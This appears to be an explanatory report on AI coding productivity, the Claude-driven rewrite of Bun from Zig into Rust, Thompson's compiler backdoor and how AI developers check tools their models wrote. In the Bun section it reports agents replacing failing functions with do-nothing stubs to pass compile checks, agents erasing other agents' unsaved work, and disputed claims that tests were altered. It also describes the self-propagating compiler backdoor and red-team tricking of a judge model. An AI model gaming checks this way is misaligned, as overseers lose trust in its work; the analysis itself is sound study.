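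The gains from newer models may also be larger than these averages. Among Claude Code's earliest adopters, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The developers in the study all adopted their tools before 2026.

### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model. Turning code into a release takes several stages, and each needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. Extra code is a poor substitute for that effort, so a stage with too few people limits everything after it. The researchers fitted their model to the autocomplete results and got this rule:

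gain at the next stage = (0.75 × gain⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A gain of 1.5 means 50% more output. The 0.75 reflects how strongly each stage depends on the one before it. The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. With an elasticity of 1 or above, an unlimited supply of code could raise output without limit, but at 0.25 additional code soon stops raising output.

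Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines. The rule predicts 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and, three stages later, 1.09 times as many releases. The researchers measured a similar increase in releases, 1.10 times. Even with an unlimited supply of lines, releases would rise by only about 9%. Supervised agents did better, which fits the researchers' view that agents also help with later stages.

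The model is more an illustration than a measurement. The researchers fitted two numbers to five results, and they call the model highly stylised. It assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, although people who write less code could spend more time on review. If AI tools write longer code for the same job, part of the fall from lines to files comes from the extra length, not from a shortage of human effort.

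### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues examined four places where people get software. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. After falling for years, new apps on Google Play recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration. These figures count new releases, and downloads and ratings come closer to measuring value.

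More new apps were released, but their total use did not rise. In the three stores with usage data, the total downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The researchers conclude that most of the additional apps are not reaching users. But if new apps in Apple's store doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month over that period, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. So some of the extra apps probably found a small audience, even though total use stayed flat.

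The apps could be worse, or people may have no more time to find and try them, and the data don't show which. Three months is a short time for an app to attract users, and a download doesn't show how useful the app is. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own staff, which never appears in an app store.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's estimates of its own productivity gains range from less than double to eightfold. The highest is the increase since 2024 in lines of code merged per engineer per day. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

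Anthropic polled 130 staff on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, but it had raised it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold estimate to about 2.7-fold. Anthropic's staff may be better or worse judges than those developers, and they used a far stronger model.

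The lowest figure is for the pace of AI development. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 says that AI has not produced a lasting doubling in the company's speed of model development by its own measures, and that outside testing is consistent with this. The wording sets no lower limit, so the gain could be 10% or 90%.

METR (2026) evaluated, as an outside party, whether AI had already dramatically accelerated AI research at Anthropic and whether Opus 5.5 would do so. METR received no payment, but it had access to the model for only ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary. The evaluation focused mainly on what the model could do on long, difficult tasks, which is indirect evidence of how fast a whole company works.

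All three of Anthropic's figures could be accurate. Developing a model also requires choosing experiments and having enough computing power to run them, so more code doesn't necessarily lead to a new model much sooner. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The company would probably not have spent that long on those errors, so it would be misleading to count the four years as time saved. Users benefit from having fewer errors.

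### Where the rest of the time goes

Even if a tool makes coding several times faster, the time to deliver a feature falls much less. Suppose that coding takes 40% of the total time and becomes five times faster, while everything else takes as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5) = 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.08) ≈ 1.5

A feature that used to take ten days, four of them spent coding, now takes 6.8 days because the coding takes 0.8 days and the other work still takes six. Even if coding took no time at all, the feature would take six days, making delivery about 1.7 times as fast as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies it to its own organisation.

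The gain in features per engineer can be larger than the gain in delivery time. If the feature waits in a queue for two of the six other days, the engineer can work on something else then. Her own work on the feature falls from eight days to 4.8, so she can complete about 1.7 times as many features, as long as the queue doesn't grow.

None of these studies measures how much of the remaining six days is validation, but the results from Demirer and colleagues give some indication. With autocomplete, pull requests rose by 11% and releases by 10%, so nearly all of the drop in the gain came before anyone else could review the change. With supervised agents, pull requests rose by 65% but releases by only 20%. Review is a plausible reason for that difference, since review queues have grown longer at some companies, but deciding what to build and when to release it also takes time.

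If validation takes three of the six days, halving it would cut delivery to 5.3 days, almost twice as fast as the original ten. But if agents write longer changes that take 50% longer to check, delivery would take 8.3 days, only 1.2 times as fast as the original. To deliver in five days, the team would have to cut validation from three days to 1.2.

The team could do this with better tools or by checking less, as the company in He and colleagues' study appears to have done when human review fell. Checking less makes delivery look faster, but any time spent fixing faults after release must be added to those five days.

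Demirer, interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, recommends moving people from writing code to the later stages. In the example, faster coding frees 3.2 days per feature, more than the three days the team spends on validation. The team could double validation to six days and still deliver the feature in 9.8 days, slightly sooner than before it had the tools.

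## What happened when Claude rewrote the runtime beneath Claude Code?

In May 2026, Claude agents translated Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, from one programming language into another. They drafted the whole program in about two days, then spent most of the next nine days making it compile and pass its tests. This seems to be the best-documented case of a model rewriting software that its developer's own tools run on. Much of the documentation comes from Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, directed the rewrite and works for Anthropic.

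Bun is a runtime, a program that runs code written in JavaScript or TypeScript. It also installs code packages, prepares files for web browsers and runs tests. Claude Code has used it since July 2025, and Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it was buying Bun "to further accelerate Claude Code". Sumner directed the rewrite from within Claude Code, so the agents ran on the old Bun while they wrote the new one.

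### Why Bun changed languages

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which the programmer decides when to release each piece of memory. JavaScript releases memory automatically, and combining the two approaches caused leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists a sample of 13 such faults from a single release. Rust's compiler catches many such faults, but not all. *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Sumner still expected leaks wherever the program held on to memory for too long.

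Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it by hand. He asked Claude to translate it literally into Rust and keep the same structure, so that anyone who knew a Zig file would recognise the new version. On 5 May, according to heise's *AI Porting*, he told critics that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", but he merged it nine days later.

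### From a porting guide to code that compiled

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes some of its rules, including one to leave a note wherever Rust's memory rules forced the agent to rearrange the code. A second file recorded how long each stored value had to stay in memory. One agent proposed each entry, and two others checked it for mistakes. Sumner read both files himself.

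He then tried the method on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two compared it with the original and the guides, and another applied their corrections. A mistake in the guide would have been easy to correct at this point, but after the full run it could have affected hundreds of files.

The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the repository, and some used commands that set aside or erased unsaved work, including other agents' work. Sumner had Claude ban those commands and split the job across four copies of the repository, with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

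Two reviewers checked every change before an agent committed it. Like the writer, both were instances of Claude, so they may have shared its blind spots, but each worked in a new session and saw the change without the writer's reasoning. Both had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

In one case, the new code called the C library libuv to close a pipe, a channel between two programs. libuv finishes closing a pipe slightly after the call and uses the pipe's memory until then, but Rust would have released that memory as soon as the block of code ended. libuv would then have used the released memory and tried to release it again. Rust's compiler accepted the code because it can't check what a C library does with the memory it receives. A reviewer found the fault, and in the corrected version, libuv's own clean-up step releases the memory.

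Sumner doesn't say how many faults the reviewers found or how many false alarms they raised. His examples show that the reviewers were useful, but not how many faults they missed.

The complete draft did not yet work. Sumner wanted to divide it into about 100 crates, units that Rust compiles separately. Sorting out crates that depended on each other revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. A script grouped the errors by crate and file and divided them among 64 agents, again with two reviewers for each crate's changes. According to Gergely, this took from midnight until 11:30 the next morning.

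When told to make every crate compile, some agents replaced functions that contained errors with stubs, which have the right name and inputs but do none of the work. This passed the check without completing the task, as when an agent games its tests. Agents also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours. He preferred correcting the instructions to correcting the code by hand, because a better instruction applied to everything the agents wrote afterwards.

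### Getting the tests to pass

The Bun team had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on either version. Agents first had to get the new program to start. They then ran about 100 test files at a time, fixing each failure and having two reviewers check the fix. Some tests write gigabytes to disk or start around 10,000 processes, and they crashed the machine several times, even after Sumner limited the resources each could use.

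Continuous integration then ran the whole suite on Linux, macOS and Windows. Within two days of the first run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Every test passed on Linux a day and a half later, and on all platforms in the final run before the merge.

| Platform | Tests | Assertions run |
|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13) | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
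| Windows 2019 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

The last column appears to count every time an assertion ran, so one assertion inside a loop could be counted hundreds of times. Андрій-Ка's *Analysis of changes in the Bun codebase after the rewrite* searched the repository's text instead and found about 20,000 written tests. By these counts, Bun had one test per 31 lines of Zig and now has one per 45 lines of Rust. The tests cover the same behaviour as before, but the longer code has more places where a fault could go undetected.

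Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and tried some commands himself. He had also checked that the reviewers were catching real differences, and had read "a lot of the code" beside the original. He can't have read most of it, because reading all million added lines in 11 ten-hour days would have required a pace of about 150 lines a minute.

Anderson describes commits of this size as nearly impossible for people to review, and code that nobody has read may be harder to debug later. Sumner thinks anyone who understands the Zig code will understand its translation. That is reasonable for the older parts of Bun, which people wrote by hand, but less convincing for the newer parts, because Anderson quotes Sumner as saying the team hadn't typed code itself "for many months".

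The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, excluding Sumner's time and all later fixes. A participant in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a thread on a Zig programmers' forum, says that a conventional rewrite would have produced ordinary Rust, whereas Bun's team still has to turn a literal translation into ordinary Rust. The team plans to do this gradually. Even so, $165,000 is far less than three engineers would cost for a year.

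### Two faults that got through

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions that the rewrite had caused, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One involved assertions inside the program, which stop it if something that should be true is false. In simplified form, the Zig code and its Rust translation looked like this:

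```text
Zig:    assert(add_file(f) == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)
```

In Zig, "assert" is an ordinary function, so the program must run "add_file" to make the comparison. When Rust's compiler makes a release build, the optimised version that users install, it removes the whole "debug_assert!" line, including the call to "add_file". In Bun, that call registered a file with the development server, which updates a web page as the programmer edits it. Debug builds worked, but in release builds some projects that used React, a library for building web pages, failed with an error after an edit.

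The test suite evidently had no test that combined a release build, this kind of React project and an edit that triggered the fault. A reviewer comparing the two lines would have seen an almost word-for-word translation. To find the fault, the reviewer had to know that Rust drops the line from release builds and that "add_file" changes state as well as returning a value. A text search for "debug_assert!" lines that call other functions would have listed places to check.

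Another regression concerned the list in which Bun stores long file names. When the list fills up, Bun adds overflow blocks. In the Zig version each block held 2,048 names, but an agent had set the size to 64 as a temporary value, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one. Nobody replaced it. Sumner's figures fit a list with 8,192 places and up to 4,095 extra blocks:

old limit = 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 ≈ 8.4 million names

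new limit = 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Bun crashed when some users' projects exceeded the new limit. Tests on smaller projects would pass with either block size. The reviewers may have accepted the temporary value because, according to the comment, it would be replaced, though Sumner doesn't explain how it stayed in the code. It resembles the stubs he had told the agents to stop writing, but it was harder to spot because it worked for almost everyone.

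The crash also exposed an older off-by-one error in the Zig code for this list, which Claude had copied into the Rust version. Nobody could trigger the error in practice when the limit was 8.4 million. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of the list without warning. Rust stopped the program instead, which is annoying for the user but safer.

### Claude Code used it first

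After the code was merged, users could try the new version of Bun through its canary channel, which distributes unfinished versions, while the stable version remained in Zig. Claude Code switched to the new version on 17 June, about nine weeks before the stable release of Bun 1.4 on 20 August. In July, Willison (2026) found a Bun version number that had not yet been released and the names of 563 Rust source files in his own installation of Claude Code.

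Sumner reports that Claude Code started about 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Running on so many people's machines is a demanding test, and few projects have an in-house product this large to try a new version on. But Claude Code is a single application, and it probably doesn't use the development server that broke in React projects or handle hundreds of thousands of file names.

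Prisma, a database company outside Anthropic, tested the new Bun on its servers, which can sit idle, pause and later resume. The old Bun had leaked memory and failed to recover connections after a pause. A Prisma engineer told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same conditions "perfectly", and Prisma launched a public beta on it.

Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the last Zig release. In one test, after building the same project 2,000 times, the old Bun used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one used 609 MB. The 128 fixes don't clearly outweigh the 19 regressions, because people had years to find bugs in the old version and only eight weeks in the new one.

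Some of the improvements may also have had little to do with Rust. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, points out in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the technique Sumner credits for a 2–5% gain in speed was available in Zig too, and that the work that made Bun's program file smaller could also have been done in Zig. Kelley has a stake in this, since Bun was the best-known program written in Zig and used to donate $60,000 a year to the Zig project.

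The search for faults continued after the merge. Changelog's *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of Bun's commits, lists fixes for 36 security issues in the week of the merge, but not how many of those issues the rewrite had introduced. By 8 July, Anthropic's automated security reviewer had examined the code 11 times, and the team had addressed its findings.

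The team had also begun fuzzing every parser in Bun around the clock. When the fuzzer finds a fault, Claude writes a fix and a person reviews it. Around 100 billion runs had led to only about 15 pull requests, which is reassuring, at least about crashes. Sumner says the team was already fuzzing Bun's runtime functions before the rewrite, but Kelley says the team had told him it was not fuzzing anything. They may be describing different periods.

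Nobody seems to have published a later count of regressions. In *Bun 1.4*, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) claim more than 2,900 fixes since version 1.3. The release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) claim 202 more on 4 September, and those for version 1.4.3 claim another 166 on 10 October. These totals don't separate faults caused by the rewrite from old bugs and faults in new features, so they can't show whether the number of regressions is close to 19 or several times higher.

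### Did the agents change the tests?

Sumner reported that no tests were skipped or deleted in the rewrite. Critics quickly disputed that the agents had left the tests unchanged. On the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter called xiphias2 wrote that the commits made failing tests pass by changing the tests. Heise reported the same criticism from people commenting on the pull request.

Sumner replied that the merge had changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141. He said that it deleted no test files, skipped no existing tests and removed no assertions from them. The team had added five new tests, marked as skipped, to record known bugs in the new version that it hadn't yet fixed, so the suite could pass completely while those bugs remained.

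He also described one changed test, which checks that Bun reports an error instead of crashing when a settings file is nested too deeply for the available memory. The old test used 25,000 levels. The Rust version needs less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The team raised the depth to 200,000. As the critics said, the change lets the new version pass, but the test still checks the same behavior, and the greater depth reflects an improvement in the program.

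Another commenter found that an agent had added a short pause to a test, a common way to hide a timing fault. However, the commit message described the edit as undoing an earlier change, and the test's description mentions a delay of a few milliseconds, so the pause had probably been there originally. A third commenter checked several edits and found only minor changes, such as different time limits. After reading Sumner's reply, xiphias2 answered "That's great!", noted that some tests had become stricter, and wished the test changes had come in a separate pull request.

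These readers' findings in the repository fit Sumner's account. Both sides' main claims can be true, because the team could have altered some existing tests without deleting or skipping any. None of the commenters had checked all 28 files, and some couldn't get GitHub to display the changes because there were so many. An independent programmer could read fewer than 1,500 changed lines in an afternoon, and a separate pull request would have made that easy to do before the merge.

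Kelley objects to relying on the tests at all. He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to justify merging a million unread lines. Part of the answer is that a translation only needs to be no worse than the original, so the tests only had to detect differences between the two, not bugs they share. But Kelley is right that the gaps in the tests that let old bugs through can also let new ones through, as happened with the 19 regressions.

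### Unsafe code

Much of Rust programmers' criticism concerned code marked "unsafe", which bypasses some of Rust's protections. Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the word in July, covering roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. In *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*, Vanek compares Bun with uv, a Rust program with 73 unsafe blocks in about 350,000 lines. He calculates that Bun uses unsafe code 181 times as densely, but his line counts imply about 92 times.

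Either figure is high, but Bun would need plenty of unsafe code even if people had written it carefully. It relies on a JavaScript engine written in C++ and on several C libraries, and Rust treats every call to them as unsafe. Sumner says that 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line, typically a call like this. A commenter in *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, a thread on another programming forum, adds that the unsafe markings only reveal risks already in the Zig code. The markings also give the team a list of places to inspect, which Zig did not.

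The more serious problem was unsafe code that made other code look safe. The day after the merge, somebody reported a fault in PathString, a type that stores the location of a file path in memory. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes how ordinary Rust code could create a PathString, release the path's memory and then read that memory again. Rust's compiler would normally reject this, but an unsafe block inside PathString hid the fact that the PathString depended on that memory.

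According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the fault appeared only under specific patterns of use, and the proposed fix marked the function as unsafe. That marking warns other programmers but does not remove the danger.

The report used Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for violations of Rust's memory rules. Changelog's *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) reports that, within days, the team had set up Miri to test some of Bun's crates and used it to fix a serious fault in another type. Running Miri before the merge would have been better. Miri can't certify the code, though, because it checks only what happens in a particular run, as Rust's documentation explains.

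### Thousands of changes by bots

Agents now also write most of Bun's changes. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted about 15,800 commits in one month from robobun, the project's coding bot, and 790 from Sumner. He quotes Sumner as saying that most pull requests used to come from people prompting Claude but now come "from Claude prompting Claude". Bun had more than 5,000 open pull requests in August, compared with 441 for React.

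Many of these may be abandoned attempts by bots, so the number open is weak evidence about the code the team merges. The number still makes it harder for a person to find the changes that need attention, and people don't necessarily review the important ones. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026) reports that robobun wrote a fix for the fault Miri had exposed and that Claude reviewed it, but nobody had merged it at the time.

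Some users left because of this way of working. In *I've Given Up on Bun*, Hulk in Public objects only to the development process, not to either language. Piirainen lists release dates that the team announced and missed, starting with 7 July, and blames unexpected problems with the rewrite. That may be right, but the many new features in Bun 1.4 could have caused the delay on their own.

### What made the rewrite easier to check

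Sumner's agents had a working program to copy, so nobody had to decide what the new version should do. The old Bun supplied the correct answer for almost any input, and the tests could check the new code against that answer because they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Willison (2026) describes them as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of the program should pass. Each Rust file also had a Zig original beside it, and the compiler supplied thousands of precise error messages. Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun, could recognise when an agent's work looked wrong.

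Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer whom Gergely quotes, sees the rewrite as evidence that the model works best on focused tasks "with clear reward functions". Others think this understates the achievement, including Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes. Dix argues that building the verification system and directing the agents well were also impressive, and that the same approach could produce complex software elsewhere. The Bun team built much of that system, but it had been writing the tests for years before the agents started.

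Matching the old program is also a limited standard, because a perfect translation keeps the old program's bugs. If agents perfectly translated the room-booking website into Rust, it would still send July's reminders two hours early and still pass the existing tests.

The Bun team has since compared translated code with the original more thoroughly. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes another translation, of TypeScript's type checker. The new version passed all 51,210 checks that TypeScript's developers use, but the team did not consider that enough for such a complex program. The team also deliberately broke the settings of 72 open-source projects and compared the errors from the two versions, down to the line and column. Running the old and new Bun side by side on very large projects might have exposed the file-name limit before users ran into it.

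## Can AI developers trust tools that their own models wrote?

Bun's developers could compare the new version with an old one that worked. AI developers also have their models write tools that have no older version, including tools for testing the models. A fault in a testing tool could mislead the developer about both the model that wrote it and the next model. Programmers have known about a simpler form of this problem for decades, because many compilers compile themselves.

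### A fault that appears in no source code

A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of instructions that a processor runs. On the Unix operating system, the C compiler was written in C, so each version had to compile the next. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson, a creator of Unix, explained how this lets a compiler pass on behavior to later versions even after that behavior has been removed from the source code.

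His first example is harmless. Suppose programmers want to write "\v" in C for the vertical tab, a character whose number is 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise "\v", so they can't use it in the compiler's own source. Instead, they add a line that translates "\v" as 11, compile the source and install the result. The new compiler recognises "\v", so they can replace 11 with "\v" in that line and compile again. Every later compiler will translate "\v" correctly, although the number 11 no longer appears in its source.

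If they had typed 12 by mistake, every later compiler would have repeated the error, and its source would have looked perfectly correct.

Thompson used the same method to build a back door. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it put both changes into the new binary. He could then compile this version once, install it and delete both changes from the source. The login program would go on accepting his password, with no trace of the back door in the source of either program.

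*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used his compiler against another group at Bell Labs and that nobody ever detected the attack. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't entirely create themselves, no matter how carefully they read the source. Taken literally, this would mean that people can't trust almost any of the software they use.

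### Compiling twice

Wheeler's paper describes a way to detect such faults, which programmers had already discussed informally. It needs a second, independent compiler. Call the suspect binary A, the source code it supposedly came from S, and the second compiler T:

```text
Self-check:  compile S with A  →  should give A again
Stage 1:     compile S with T  →  B
Stage 2:     compile S with B  →  C
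Compare:     C with A, byte for byte
```

B won't look like A, because two compilers translate the same code into different instructions. But both should behave the way S describes, so they should produce the same output when given the same input. Here the input is S itself. The self-check confirms that A turns S into A, so if B also turns S into A, then A matches its source.

A plays no part in producing C, so it cannot insert anything into it. If A contained Thompson's back door, C would be clean and the two files would differ. They would also differ if A contained the mistaken 12, as long as T translated "\v" correctly.

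The method works only under four conditions. T, the machine it runs on and the program that compares the files must not contain the same hidden fault as A. T must interpret S as intended. Any settings that affect the output must match. The compiler must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input.

T can be slow, and it can have faults as long as they don't affect this result. For T, Wheeler recommends a compiler written by different people, ideally before A existed, because they could hardly have planted a fault aimed at A by then. An older version of A is a weaker choice, because both versions could have inherited the same fault.

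Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using GCC as the second compiler. He didn't expect many users to repeat the process, so he suggested that trusted organisations could do it and publish a digital fingerprint of each binary they had checked. This would work for secret code too, because only the organisation doing the check would need the source.

A match shows only that the binary contains nothing that isn't in the source. The source can still contain mistakes, so somebody has to read it.

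### Why this doesn't work for models

AI developers could use Wheeler's method on the compilers behind ordinary tools such as Bun, but not on the models that write those tools.

A model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are its closest equivalent to a binary, and its training data and training program are the closest equivalent to source code. If a developer repeated the training and got exactly the same weights, that would confirm where the weights came from. Wheeler's check is valuable because people can then inspect the source code, but nobody could read the training data and work out how the model would handle time zones, for example.

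Models are also too unpredictable for their programs to be compared byte for byte. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random. The same agent can therefore write two quite different programs from one request, and the comparison would raise an alarm almost every time, even if both programs were correct. A second model might also interpret the request differently, because a request like "send a reminder an hour before the meeting" has no published definition, as the C language does.

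Differential testing doesn't need identical code, but it covers only the inputs a team tries. Wheeler considers random tests of this kind extremely unlikely to find a back door like Thompson's, which acts only when the compiler is given particular programs. Random tests are better at finding accidental faults, but models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so two programs written by different models may be wrong in the same way.

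In one respect, AI-written tools are easier to check than Thompson's compiler. If a model makes a time-zone mistake in a testing tool, the mistake is visible in the source code. But finding it takes a reader who knows about time zones, and increasingly that reader is another copy of the same model. The model's tendency to make the mistake isn't written down anywhere. A model could in principle also plant faults deliberately, as Thompson did, but the failures described below appear to have been accidents.

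### How Anthropic and OpenAI check their own tools

Anthropic's Claude Code team reserves human review for the changes that could do the most damage. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Willison interviews two of its members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. Claude reviews every change. Code owners, the people responsible for particular parts of the code, must also read and approve critical changes to the core of the product. They do the same for changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request. Only Claude now reviews changes to what Wu calls the outer layers.

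The team took more than six months to reach that point. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped reviewing particular files once the automated reviewer was, in Wu's words, "catching 100% of the issues there". That record may be weaker evidence than it sounds. If people had found 20 faults in those files and the automated reviewer had caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. The record also leaves out any faults that people missed. Once people stop reviewing those files, the team can no longer use their findings to tell whether the automated reviewer has got worse.

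Incidents later provide some evidence. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds the change to a set of test cases for the automated reviewer and reruns those tests before switching to a new model. This set is a good standard because the code in it is known to have caused problems in actual use, but it can contain only faults that somebody noticed.

Anthropic's staff get new features before customers do, and the team releases a feature only if enough staff keep using it. This shows whether people want the feature, but it is less useful for finding faults that arise only in unusual conditions. The team also runs public and internal tests on the system prompt, but Wu says it still doesn't have "complete confidence" that a given edit improves the results.

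Anthropic also hired outside testers for one feature, auto mode, which lets Claude Code act without asking the user's permission each time. A second Claude model judges whether each action is acceptable, and the testers tried to trick it with malicious instructions. Wu says the team dealt with every problem the testers found, but she doesn't claim that the second model catches everything.

OpenAI has removed people from more of the process for one internal product. In *Harness engineering* (2026), Lopopolo, an engineer at the company, reports that people wrote none of the product's code. Over five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven used the coding agent Codex to merge about 1,500 pull requests. The engineers set priorities, turn user feedback into requirements and check the results. They can review code changes but don't have to. Codex reviews its own work, requests reviews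 from other agents and revises the code until they all approve.

The repository now holds about a million lines, so the average pull request must have added more than 600. At the team's reported rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read over 2,000 lines a day to cover everything.

Codex also wrote the tests, the continuous integration settings, the evaluation harnesses (software that sets an AI system test tasks and scores the results) and the dashboards for monitoring the product, so the same misunderstanding could appear in the code, the test, the review and the dashboard. The team also has evidence from outside these checks, because Codex runs the actual application and reads its logs, and hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers have used the product. These users would notice a crash but might miss a wrong number that looked plausible.

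Some of the team's practices give up certainty for speed. For example, when a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change indefinitely. If a new fault makes a test fail in 30% of runs and one pass is enough, the fault gets through 70% of the time with one attempt and 91% of the time with two. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce so much, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work, though he says this approach would be irresponsible for a team with lower output. That seems fair for an internal product whose users can complain to the people who run it. It would be harder to defend for a tool that scores models, because a wrong score may look just like a right one.

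Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote some general rules and had Codex regularly search for violations and submit corrections. Codex had been passing on its own earlier mistakes, rather like the compiler with the mistaken 12, but people could see these mistakes in the source and remove them. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design will stay over several years.

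OpenAI also used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to help develop the model. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Its role was more modest than that phrase suggests, as staff used the early versions to debug the training run, manage the model's release and diagnose test results and evaluations. The product announcement doesn't report how many of the model's diagnoses were right or how anyone checked them.

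### Six faults that Anthropic's checks missed

Anthropic's September 2025 post-mortem and its April 2026 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* are unusually detailed accounts of the company's own failures. Each describes three changes that made Claude or Claude Code worse.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, longer on some platforms | Worse answers |
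| A wrong setting disrupted text generation | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| A compiler fault affected the choice of words | Late August to 4 or 12 September 2025, depending on the model | Worse answers |
| Claude Code thought less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Less intelligent work |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
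| A new instruction limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse code |

Anthropic doesn't say whether people or Claude wrote these changes, so the post-mortems are evidence about the company's checks but not about whether AI-written code is worse than human-written code.

The routing fault shows how an average can hide a problem. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so even if all of them had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

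The compiler fault is the closest of the six to Thompson's example, though nobody planted it. Some copies of Claude run on Google's TPU chips, which have their own compiler. To save time, the compiler did some calculations with more precise numbers than others. Two steps could then give different results for which word was most likely, and that word was sometimes left out of the candidates. Anthropic's engineers had found part of the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

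In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a second fault, in a fast method for finding the most likely words. In certain configurations, the method sometimes gave completely wrong results. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which calculations ran before it, or on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers' test code gave correct results on ordinary processors. That comparison served a similar purpose to Wheeler's second compiler, because it suggested that the mistake arose in the TPU version and not in the code itself. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

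Its evaluations had missed all three faults. Anthropic gives several reasons:

- Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could still complete a test task.
- Different platforms had different symptoms, which made the complaints look random.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults had appeared.
- The evaluations were noisy, and staff had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes.

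In the first of the 2026 changes, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort level because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the tool seemed frozen. Based on its tests, the company expected slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits, which it considered a good tradeoff. The change passed verification because the software did what Anthropic intended, but it failed validation because users disagreed with the tradeoff.

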